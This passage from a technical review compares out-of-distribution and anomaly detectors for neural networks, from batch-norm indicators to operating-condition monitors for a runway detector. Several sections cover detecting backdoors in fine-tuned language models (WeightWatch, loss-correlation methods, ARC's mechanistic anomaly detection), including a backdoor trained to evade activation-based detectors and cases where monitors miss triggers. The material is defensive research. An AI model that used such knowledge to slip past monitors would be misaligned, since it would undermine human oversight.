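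| Indicator | Random noise | House numbers | Handwritten digits | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.871 |
| Angle | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.884 |
| Angle, positive weights only | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.943 | 0.861 |
| Batch-normalisation means | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.940 | 0.342 |
| Sum of indicators | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.889 |
| Trained linear classifier | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.908 |

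Using the stored batch-normalisation means detects noise perfectly but does worse than guessing on Tiny ImageNet, because Tiny ImageNet photographs usually lie closer to those means than CIFAR-10's test images do. These indicators catch large statistical differences but miss new classes in similar-looking photographs.

Begon and Geurts added most of the indicators together to get one dependable score. The indicators have very different scales, and without familiar images they couldn't measure each indicator's usual mean and spread. So they ran random noise through the network and standardised each indicator by its mean and standard deviation on the noise. The sum ranked second in nearly every setting, behind the trained linear classifier.

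On Tiny ImageNet, even that classifier improved the AUROC by only about two percentage points over the sum, so better weights for the indicators would gain little there. Most of the remaining error seems to come from a lack of information in the indicators, though a nonlinear classifier might extract more information from them.

### How sharply the layers respond

BLOOD, the detector by Jelenić and colleagues, measures the changes between layers instead of the final features. They expect training to produce smooth transitions between layers for familiar inputs, because each layer learns to turn the previous layer's representation into a slightly more abstract one. Training doesn't smooth the transitions for inputs it never covers, so those should stay rough.

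Here "smooth" means that a small change in one layer's activations causes only a small change in the next layer's. The Jacobian matrix J lists these sensitivities, with one entry for the effect of each activation in layer l on each activation in layer l + 1. BLOOD adds up the squares of the entries:

φ_l(x) = Σᵢⱼ J²ᵢⱼ

A higher total means a rougher transition and a less familiar input.

Computing the whole matrix is slow because the usual software needs one pass per column, or 768 passes for a layer with 768 activations. BLOOD instead draws two random vectors, v and w, and computes (wᵀJv)². If their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of this square is φ. For example, suppose J has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so φ is 5. If each entry of v and w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, wᵀJv is ±3 half the time and ±1 the other half, so its square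 averages (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

Jelenić and colleagues draw the entries from a normal distribution and average over 50 pairs. The estimate then has a standard deviation of at least 20% of the true value, so BLOOD can easily miss small differences in smoothness.

BLOOD was tested on two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, fine-tuned to classify eight kinds of text. The OOD inputs were sentences from a large, varied collection. The table gives some of the AUROCs for the version of BLOOD that uses only the last transition between layers.

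| Network and familiar text | BLOOD | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, news topics | 0.620 | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.826 |
| RoBERTa, patents | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.858 | 0.974 |
| ELECTRA, news topics | 0.803 | 0.768 | 0.798 | 0.861 |
| ELECTRA, question types | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| ELECTRA, patents | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.846 | 0.983 |

This version beat every other method that needs no training data on seven of the eight datasets with ELECTRA, but on only three with RoBERTa. Averaging over all the layers worked better on some RoBERTa datasets and much worse on others, and an engineer without OOD examples couldn't tell which version to use. Mahalanobis distance, which uses training data, beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

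Although BLOOD uses no training examples, its performance also depends on how hard the training task was. When the team kept only two of the patent classes, ELECTRA's AUROC with BLOOD fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while the softmax score's rose from 0.786 to 0.932. The suggested explanation is that a hard task forces larger changes to the network, which smooth the transitions for familiar text and can roughen them for other text, whereas an easy task leaves the transitions for other text mostly unchanged.

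Two harder tests separated new content from new style. In the first, half of the topics in a set of newsgroup posts were familiar and the other half were OOD. BLOOD's AUROC with RoBERTa was 0.616, below the softmax score's 0.695 and Mahalanobis distance's 0.720. In the second, models trained to judge film reviews received reviews of businesses. BLOOD beat all the other methods, with AUROCs of 0.627 for RoBERTa and 0.594 for ELECTRA, but the models were more accurate on the business reviews than on the film reviews, so flagging the business reviews would mostly have meant flagging correct answers.

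### Nudging the input

The LessWrong post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* proposes a less demanding test. A user changes the input slightly, runs both versions through the network, and measures the cosine similarity between their activations at a middle layer. If the similarity falls only a little, the test treats the input as unfamiliar.

According to its author, a network discards information that doesn't matter for its task. For instance, a ReLU activation turns every negative number into zero. Training should preserve fine distinctions among the inputs that matter and "pinch" the rest of the input space, so that different unfamiliar inputs produce nearly the same activations. A small change within a pinched region should therefore have little effect.

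A reader objected in the comments that the topic already had a literature and linked six papers. The author replied that each method either needed a dataset or relied on classifiers being less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and so didn't answer the question in the title. That fairly described much of the field, since the list included Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure. But softmax confidence needs only the network, so a proper test would have compared the new score with it.

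The evidence in the post is thin, mainly a few photographs, some with scribbles drawn over them. One reader doubted that much could be concluded from four images. The same reader asked why a network's activations shouldn't change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others, which would make the test fail. In reply, the author explained why the average sensitivity might differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but not why the two ranges wouldn't overlap.

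The post and BLOOD also make opposite predictions. Jelenić and colleagues expect activations to respond weakly to a nudge when the input is familiar, while the post predicts a strong response. Both could be right, because BLOOD adds up raw sensitivities between neighbouring layers, whereas the post uses cosine similarity, which measures only changes in direction. A nudge that moves activations from (10, 0) to (10, 1) lowers the cosine to 0.995, while one that moves them from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers it to 0.707, although the raw change is the same. But an engineer with a new kind of network would need examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to find out which response indicates an unfamiliar one.

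### Reading the difference between two models

Many language models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, so their weights can be compared with that model's. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this comparison to look for behaviour that fine-tuning added, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on.

Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in two matrices of every layer. Singular value decomposition then splits each difference into a sum of simple parts:

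ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to activations along v and adds to the output along u, and a larger σ means a stronger effect. If fine-tuning had taught the model only one new behavior, the first part might capture nearly all of it. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest u directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

To monitor the model, an operator runs ordinary conversations through it and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. The operator flags any later conversation in which a token (a word or word fragment) has a similarity outside one of these ranges. This is essentially a box monitor that takes its axes from the weights. Its edges still come from data, and Zhong and Raghunathan used two collections of chats, WildChat and UltraChat, to set them.

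The table gives the latest results. The last three rows cover models whose developers had tried to remove certain knowledge or harmful behaviour. In those rows, "flagged" means WeightWatch detected a conversation about the removed material.

| Fine-tuned models | Conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, low-rank fine-tuning, four triggers | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
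| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning, fifth trigger | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoors, full fine-tuning, three triggers | 93.33% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoors, poisoned human feedback | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter facts removed | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cyber knowledge removed | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Harmful answers blocked | 95.42% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the fifth trigger. They think this trigger did worse because its words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the chats that set the ranges. A repeat with different trigger words had much better results. If their explanation is right, the reference data caused the failure by widening the ranges.

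The detector also needs more ordinary conversations than the paper's term "data-free" suggests. If n conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The real rate can fall faster, because one unusual conversation may set records on many directions at once.

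After an alarm, WeightWatch widens the range to include the new value, so the same trigger may pass the next time. The reported rates are for the first time a trigger appears.

WeightWatch needs the base model as well as the fine-tuned one. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others. In their forum summary, *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, they add that the method assumes the singular vectors are the right directions to look at, and that it can't handle superposition, in which a network stores several concepts in overlapping directions.

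WeightWatch also targets different inputs than an OOD detector does. A prompt with a backdoor trigger closely matches part of the fine-tuning data, so the weights contain a trace of it. A question about a subject that neither model ever trained on leaves no trace in ΔW, so there is no particular reason to expect WeightWatch to flag it.

### Right answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection moves further from the input and checks whether the network produced its output in the usual way. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano posted in November 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, starts with the example of a diamond in a vault and a system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting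 information that a model has but doesn't report.

The system might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will stay in place or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes finding an explanation, from cases without tampering, for why the predictions normally show a diamond, and then checking whether that explanation still holds for a new input.

Testing this directly would require a model known to behave deceptively, so researchers use substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) studied models that others had trained to follow unusual rules in certain contexts. The team fitted detectors to internal features from trusted examples and tried many combinations of features and scores. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but not on all of them.

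In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether trusted examples can account for what the network does with a new input. If the network uses the same internal machinery for two pictures, small changes to its weights should raise or lower the loss on both together. They sample many slightly altered copies of the network, record each copy's loss on both pictures, and compute the correlation between the two sets of losses. For the new picture, the loss uses the network's own prediction as the label, because the correct label is unknown.

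These invented losses come from four altered copies of a network that labels all three pictures "dog". The third picture shows a cat with a small checkerboard that triggers a backdoor.

| Picture | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cat with trigger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

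The score averages these correlations over the trusted set. A variant tried on image classifiers averages them within each class and takes the highest result, since a normal image of a dog only needs to resemble other images of dogs.

Keenan and colleagues explain the separation through the curvature of the loss. A stealthy backdoor must not disturb the network's ordinary answers, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the ordinary loss. Ordinary pictures depend mostly on other weight changes, so the two losses depend on few of the same ones. The separation is only approximate in real networks.

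They compared their method with seven defences on image classifiers, using a rating that combines protection and cost:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing is rated 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% while lowering accuracy by four percentage points is rated 0.93. The best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These figures assume the cut-off that gives the highest rating, which an operator could find only by knowing which test images contain a trigger. The lead was smaller, 0.63 to 0.59, when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images.

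On language models, the team compared the method with detectors that use activations. One of these, TED, tracks how an input's position relative to other examples changes from layer to layer. These are the AUROCs for a small model, Gemma 2-2B, after the longest fine-tuning tested for each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
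| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Training to hide the trigger's activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third backdoor's designers trained it to evade detectors based on activations. The detector based on loss correlations caught it perfectly, but this result doesn't show how well that detector would work if an attacker trained a backdoor to evade it.

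Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on OOD inputs preliminary. When they mapped the correlations in a CIFAR-10 network in two dimensions, images of house numbers formed their own clusters. The method was also competitive on a standard OOD benchmark. It requires much more computation than a Mahalanobis score, so they suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using this method to check the inputs it flags.

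It also requires a trusted set of examples, which can be small and can come from outside the training data. Some contamination is tolerable, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. But someone has to know that the network handled these examples in the normal way, and a correct answer isn't enough to show that. Because the method compares each input with reference examples, it isn't model-centric by this reference's working definitions.

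### Looking inside with labelled failures

A method can also use only the network's internal activations and still need more reference data than a Mahalanobis detector does. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats activations as signals and splits them into slow and fast variations, much as an audio program splits sound into low and high notes. The idea is that these frequencies change more between layers when the network is about to make a mistake.

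In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average change was 6.99 for mistakes and 6.86 for correct answers. Given the reported spreads, that difference alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.54. The detector therefore passes these and other measurements to a second network, which is trained to predict mistakes using labelled correct and incorrect predictions, shifted images and adversarial examples.

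Its AUROCs over three training runs were 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one run did no better than chance. The paper draws both its training mistakes and its test mistakes from the CIFAR-10 validation set, which could inflate the better results if the two sets overlap. The softmax baseline scored 0.505, far below the 0.848 that Krumpl and colleagues measured for it on ImageNet. This is another reason to wait for a replication.

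### What the network still passes on

The earlier cat-dog network uses only snout length, so it ignores the airplane's metal reading of 10 and gives it the same features as an ordinary dog. Their softmax, energy and angle scores are therefore identical. Their BLOOD scores are also identical, because every layer after the first receives the same activations. A nudge also has the same effect on both. Without the reference examples, the detector no longer uses fitted averages, but its features still come from training on cats and dogs.

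Two of the methods could detect the airplane. If the network standardises both measurements before it drops the metal reading, it stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for metal. The airplane's squared standardised reading is then 100, far outside the normal range. This works because the network stores a statistic of its training data that isn't needed for classification.

The method of Keenan and colleagues could catch the airplane another way. Slightly altering the weights gives the metal measurement, which previously had no weight, a small one. The airplane's loss then changes sharply because its metal reading is 10. If the alterations are small and affect both weights equally, the airplane's loss has a correlation of about 0.48 with the loss of a trusted dog at (5, 0), compared with 0.98 for an ordinary dog at (5, 1). Here the information that reveals the airplane comes from the raw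 input, but a trusted dog is still needed to show that 0.48 is low.

Real networks keep more traces of training than this one does, and different scores respond to different traces, as the gap between BLOOD and softmax on patents shows. Two scores are independent in the sense that they can fail on different inputs, but both still depend on what the network learned in training.

### Where to put the cut-off

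Without familiar examples, an operator also has little basis for setting the threshold. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the middle half of the familiar images scored between −153.4 and −123.0 on Begon and Geurts's sum of indicators, where higher means less familiar. The middle half of the Tiny ImageNet images scored between −120.6 and −79.2. A cut-off near −121 would separate these two ranges, but the network's weights give no indication of that number.

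Begon and Geurts recommend collecting a few inputs after deployment and having a person label them as ID or OOD. Because the detector produces only one number per input, a small sample may be enough, unless OOD inputs are rare. If nobody can label the inputs, an operator can estimate what share of them is OOD and flag that share, starting from the highest scores. If she guesses 10% but the true share is 2%, she flags 100 of 1,000 inputs, and at least 80 of those are false alarms, however good the score is.

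Another option is to split the scores into two groups automatically, but this works only if OOD inputs are common enough to form a group and score far from familiar ones, which near-OOD inputs seldom do. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off so that it flags, say, 5% of the trusted examples. As with any other detector, that rate can change with fog or a new camera.

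## Can error prediction or human-written rules do better?

An operator usually cares more about whether the network's answer is right than about where the input came from. One proposal is therefore to predict the network's errors directly. Another is to check each input against rules written by people, who may know things that the training set doesn't contain.

### Errors instead of origins

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope if the network's answer for it is wrong, whatever distribution it came from. Suppose the cat-dog-truck classifier labels 1,000 pictures, and sketches count as OOD along with new classes:

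| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 900 photographs of dogs, labelled "dog" | 40 photographs of dogs, labelled "cat" |
| OOD | 30 sketches of dogs, labelled "dog" | 30 foxes, labelled "dog" |

A perfect OOD detector flags the bottom row, so it catches 30 of the 70 errors but also rejects 30 correct answers. A perfect error predictor flags the right-hand column, which contains all 70 errors and no correct answers.

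With this definition, nobody has to decide how much a picture must change before it counts as OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. None of the steps marks an obvious boundary, but each prediction is either right or wrong, at least until the picture is so washed out that people can't agree on what it shows.

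The team then worked out how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which test images were OOD. They tested two network designs on each of 27 OOD sets, which covered new classes, altered images and adversarial examples. For new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct answers.

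The share of errors an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If a network is 93.7% accurate on familiar images and half of its inputs show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of its errors. If only one input in 100 shows a new class, the same detector catches 14%, because most of the errors are mistakes on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors under each aim and got different rankings. For example, a box monitor caught the largest share of the networks' errors but did not rank first at finding OOD images.

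### The old baseline does well

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao built a benchmark on the same principle, with ImageNet as the familiar set. A detector should accept the images the classifier gets right and reject those it gets wrong, so the correct decision about an image can change with the classifier. On the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R, a standard ResNet-50 was 36.2% accurate and a CLIP version was 60.6% accurate. Rejecting all these images would discard many correct answers from CLIP, while accepting them all would let through mostly wrong answers from the standard network.

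The maximum softmax probability was the best of five scores at finding misclassified ImageNet photographs with every classifier tested. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on images with an altered appearance. On images from new classes, no score was consistently best.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, using nine detectors, 45 classifiers and eight test sets. They counted a decision as wrong if the detector rejected a correct answer or accepted an incorrect one. With a VGG19 classifier and a threshold that accepted 99% of the correctly classified training images, the softmax baseline was wrong on 31.8% of images on average, ReAct on 33.7% and ViM on 68.3%. At a 95% threshold, ReAct did slightly better than the baseline, with 21.2% against 21.8%.

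Zhu and colleagues also showed that the choice of ID images can reverse which of two detectors does better. On a ResNet-50, the baseline's FPR@95 for new classes was 27.5 percentage points worse than GradNorm's when all the ImageNet validation images counted as ID. When only the correctly classified images counted, the baseline's was 16.6 points better. Misclassified images tend to have low softmax scores, which pull the baseline's threshold down.

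The baseline is strong because a classifier's top probability estimates the chance that its label is correct. If the probabilities were exactly right for every familiar image, an image with a top probability of 0.7 would have a 30% chance of being mislabelled, and no other score could rank the errors better. Real probabilities are only approximately right, and they mean little for an image from a new class, because its true label isn't one of the classifier's options.

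*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that, in careful evaluations, elaborate scores have rarely predicted errors better than simple ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that most feature-based detectors add little to softmax confidence, because they mainly measure how well the classes separate, which the softmax score already reflects. They report an improvement with their method, CANARY, which instead takes the part of an image's features that lies outside the pattern of familiar images and measures how typical that part is for the predicted class.

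CANARY matched or improved on the softmax baseline in 382 of 385 combinations of network and distribution shift by one measure of error prediction, and in 379 by AUROC, but its gains shrink as the baseline gets better. It is still data-centric, since it needs familiar examples to estimate what is typical.

### Learning from past mistakes

Having a detector predict the network's errors instead of flagging OOD inputs doesn't by itself give it new information. Guérin and colleagues stress that error predictors and OOD detectors are usually built the same way, by fitting a description of normal inputs to the network's training data. They differ in how researchers evaluate them.

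An error predictor should probably be fitted without the training images that the classifier gets wrong, since there is no reason to teach it that these are safe. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, and barely changed the share of its alarms that were correct.

An engineer can also train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues describe such a method by Corbière's group, in which the second network takes as input the first one's activations just before the output and estimates the chance that the prediction is correct. But 127 mistakes are not many to train on, so she will probably want more from held-out data. Those will still come only from the kinds of input that somebody has already collected and labelled.

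The toy cat-dog classifier uses only snout length, and on real pets it makes mistakes only when that measurement is close to zero. At 0.1, the label "dog" is wrong 27% of the time, and at 5.5 it is practically never wrong. An error predictor that has learned this pattern perfectly will accept the airplane, because its pointed nose measures 5.5. Training on examples of mislabelled airplanes would help only if the predictor also received the metal reading, which is not among the classifier's features.

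Existing monitors also predict errors better on some tasks than on others. Hashemi and colleagues' clustered Gaussian monitor caught 21.7% of the misclassified images on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on a traffic-sign network.

In some systems the errors do fall on unusual inputs. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts from eight hardware performance counters. On the inputs where the model failed, all eight counters had different distributions than in the training data. But no single counter was enough to detect the failures, so a monitor for this model has to combine them.

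*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, to mean an input that fails to activate the internal features the network's final stage relies on, even if the picture looks normal and the output is confident. Checking for these features could catch an answer that has no proper basis. But the network learns the features in training, and their presence doesn't guarantee a right answer. The toy airplane would pass the check because it activates the snout feature that "dog" depends on.

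### Rules about road signs

Traffic regulations describe road signs without reference to any set of photographs. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, turned this knowledge into rules such as

is a stop sign → is red ∧ is an octagon

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Three separate networks identify a sign's type, colour and shape, and a logic program checks whether the three answers are consistent. With 43 types of sign and 40 combinations of colour and shape, there are 1,720 possible sets of answers. Each type has only one permitted colour and shape, so the rules allow 43 of these sets.

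In one test, the classifier labelled an unrelated picture a "priority road" sign with 100% confidence. The system flagged the picture because German priority signs are yellow squares and the other networks detected a red square. The system could also give the operator a reason for the flag, which a single outlier score doesn't provide.

If an input breaks no rule, the full system scores it by adding up its networks' softmax-based outlier scores. The table gives AUROCs on traffic signs, 16 classes of primates and 33 kinds of fruit. The "several networks" row shows results for the same networks without the rules.

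| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.9904 | 0.9495 | 0.9640 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9970 | 0.9818 | 0.9986 |
| Several networks, no rules | 0.9977 | 0.9589 | 0.9819 |
| Rules alone | 0.8608 | 0.7390 | 0.7455 |
| Several networks with rules | 0.9985 | 0.9219 | 0.9851 |

On traffic signs, most of the gain over the softmax baseline came from using several networks, and the rules added a little more. On primates, the rules made detection worse. These rules came from a hierarchy of categories, in which a gibbon must be an ape and can't be a monkey. Eight networks had to agree. If each network were right 98% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all eight would be right on only 85% of familiar images.

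Some of these false alarms were useful because they flagged images with the wrong species label. Of the primate images that the rules wrongly rejected as OOD, 46.8% had the wrong label, compared with 18.6% of all the familiar images. An OOD benchmark counts the rejection of these mislabeled images as a detector error, while an error-based benchmark would count it as a success.

The rules come from outside the training set, but they rely on trained networks to recognise colours and shapes. Kirchheim and colleagues used separate networks to make shared mistakes less likely, but trained all three on the same photographs. If the only octagons in those photographs are stop signs, the shape network can learn to look for the word "STOP" instead of counting sides. If the classifier then mistook another red object with that word on it for a stop sign, the shape network would report an octagon and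 the rules would miss the mistake.

The results suggest that the networks' mistakes coincide. If the three answers were random, only one unrelated picture in 40 would satisfy the rules. For a yes-or-no test, an AUROC of 0.8608 means that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 72 percentage points, so if the rules rarely rejected a real sign, about 28% of the unrelated pictures must have passed. Adding a fourth network, trained on outliers to tell signs from other things, raised the full system's AUROC to 0.9994, but it used more data.

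Rules of this kind take little work to write when the attributes follow from the label, as they do for road signs, because nobody has to annotate each photograph. They suit other subjects less well. For example, a rule that bananas are yellow rejects an unripe banana. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) describes strict rules as too rigid for many real applications and replaces them with probabilistic ones. In a Markov logic network, each rule has a weight, and breaking a rule of weight 3 makes a set of answers about 20 times less probable instead of impossible. Someone has to choose the weights, and fitting them to the training set brings back some of its faults.

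### Operating conditions

Engineers can also write rules based on the conditions a system was designed for, called its operational design domain. These might include a range of speeds, a region, daylight or dry weather. A monitor compares sensor readings with these limits and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them, even if the picture looks ordinary.

Dario and colleagues tested such a monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. A full system would use the runway's position in the picture to work out where the aircraft is. The monitor checks six numbers:

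| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Satellite positioning and inertial sensors could supply these numbers in an aircraft, but in the experiment they came from the records attached to each synthetic image. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set were within the limits, so the team removed the rest before training. A detector fitted to the whole set would have treated the out-of-range images as normal.

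The team compared this monitor with two others. One flags a picture as OOD if its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) or amount of edges is extreme for the training set. The other flags likely model errors, using a box monitor fitted only to the network's logits for correct detections.

They tested all three on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that did not appear in the training data. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or drew an extra box. The results below are per 1,000 pictures, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

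| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Alarms that caught an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Model errors | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, about as many as they would have caught if they had worked independently. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected 408 of every 1,000 pictures. Rejecting pictures at random would make 20% of the alarms correct, so the operating-conditions and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. Among the pictures that passed all three monitors, the error rate was still 18%, compared with 20% with no monitor.

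This comparison is a little unfair to an operating-conditions monitor, which isn't designed to predict individual errors. Its alarm means the aircraft is outside the conditions the engineers planned for, even if the network still finds the runway. The number of false alarms also depends on how many out-of-range pictures the test contains, and a normal landing approach would produce fewer.

### When the picture is degraded

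The second experiment altered the pictures but left the position and attitude records unchanged, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect the changes. The table shows results for four of the 15 alterations, again per 1,000 pictures.

| Alteration | Network errors | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct answers rejected | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: correct answers rejected |
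|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Brightness, strongest | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
| Noise, strongest | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under the strongest brightness and noise because it rejected every picture. In the strongest fog, it rejected 947 of 1,000 pictures, although the network got 707 right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, but they still conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

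The OOD monitor largely missed the frosted blur. It flagged 194 of every 1,000 blurred pictures, compared with 191 of every 1,000 unaltered ones. This blur scatters neighbouring pixels, which probably leaves all four measured properties close to normal.

The box monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it rejected nearly half of the correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that it checks the logits of the boxes the network draws. If noise makes the network miss the runway, there may be no box to check.

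The written operating conditions included clear daylight with no fog or rain. The monitor couldn't enforce this because the image records contained no weather data. A visibility sensor or an airport weather report could have provided that data, so the gap is due to equipment, not a flaw in the rule.

### Which checks bring new information

A check is independent of the training set only if its rule and its measurements both come from elsewhere.

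| Check | Source of the rule | Source of the measurements | What it can't cover | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | Past mistakes | The network's features or outputs | Kinds of mistake that are absent from its data or invisible in the features | New labels and refitting whenever the network changes |
| Road-sign rules | Traffic law | Networks trained on photographs of signs | Objects that look like a consistent sign | New rules for another country, new networks for new attributes |
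| Landing limits | Engineers' specification | Position and attitude sensors | Anything that leaves the six readings normal | Working sensors, and new limits if the intended use changes |

The landing limits are arguably the most independent check, because a satellite position doesn't depend on what the network learned about runways. But the team wrote the specification partly to fit the constraints of the tool that generated the images. Engineers may also set limits from recorded data, as the title of *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) suggests. If they use the network's own training set, the limits can exclude conditions that the set left out by accident and permit ones that it included by accident. The sensors would still provide new measurements, but the rule would no longer be a separate check on the data.

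People can also give an error predictor new information after deployment by labeling the network's mistakes. This takes time, and the first failures of each kind happen before anyone can learn from them. Because each network makes its own mistakes, a record of one network's errors may be a poor guide to its replacement's errors.

Independent checks therefore have to cover different parts of the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensors, the surrounding context, the flow of data, the model and its outputs. It adds that an OOD alarm can require engineers to retrain the model and the detector and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. If the operating conditions change, people also have to rewrite the rules, which can become as outdated as an old training set if nobody updates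 them.
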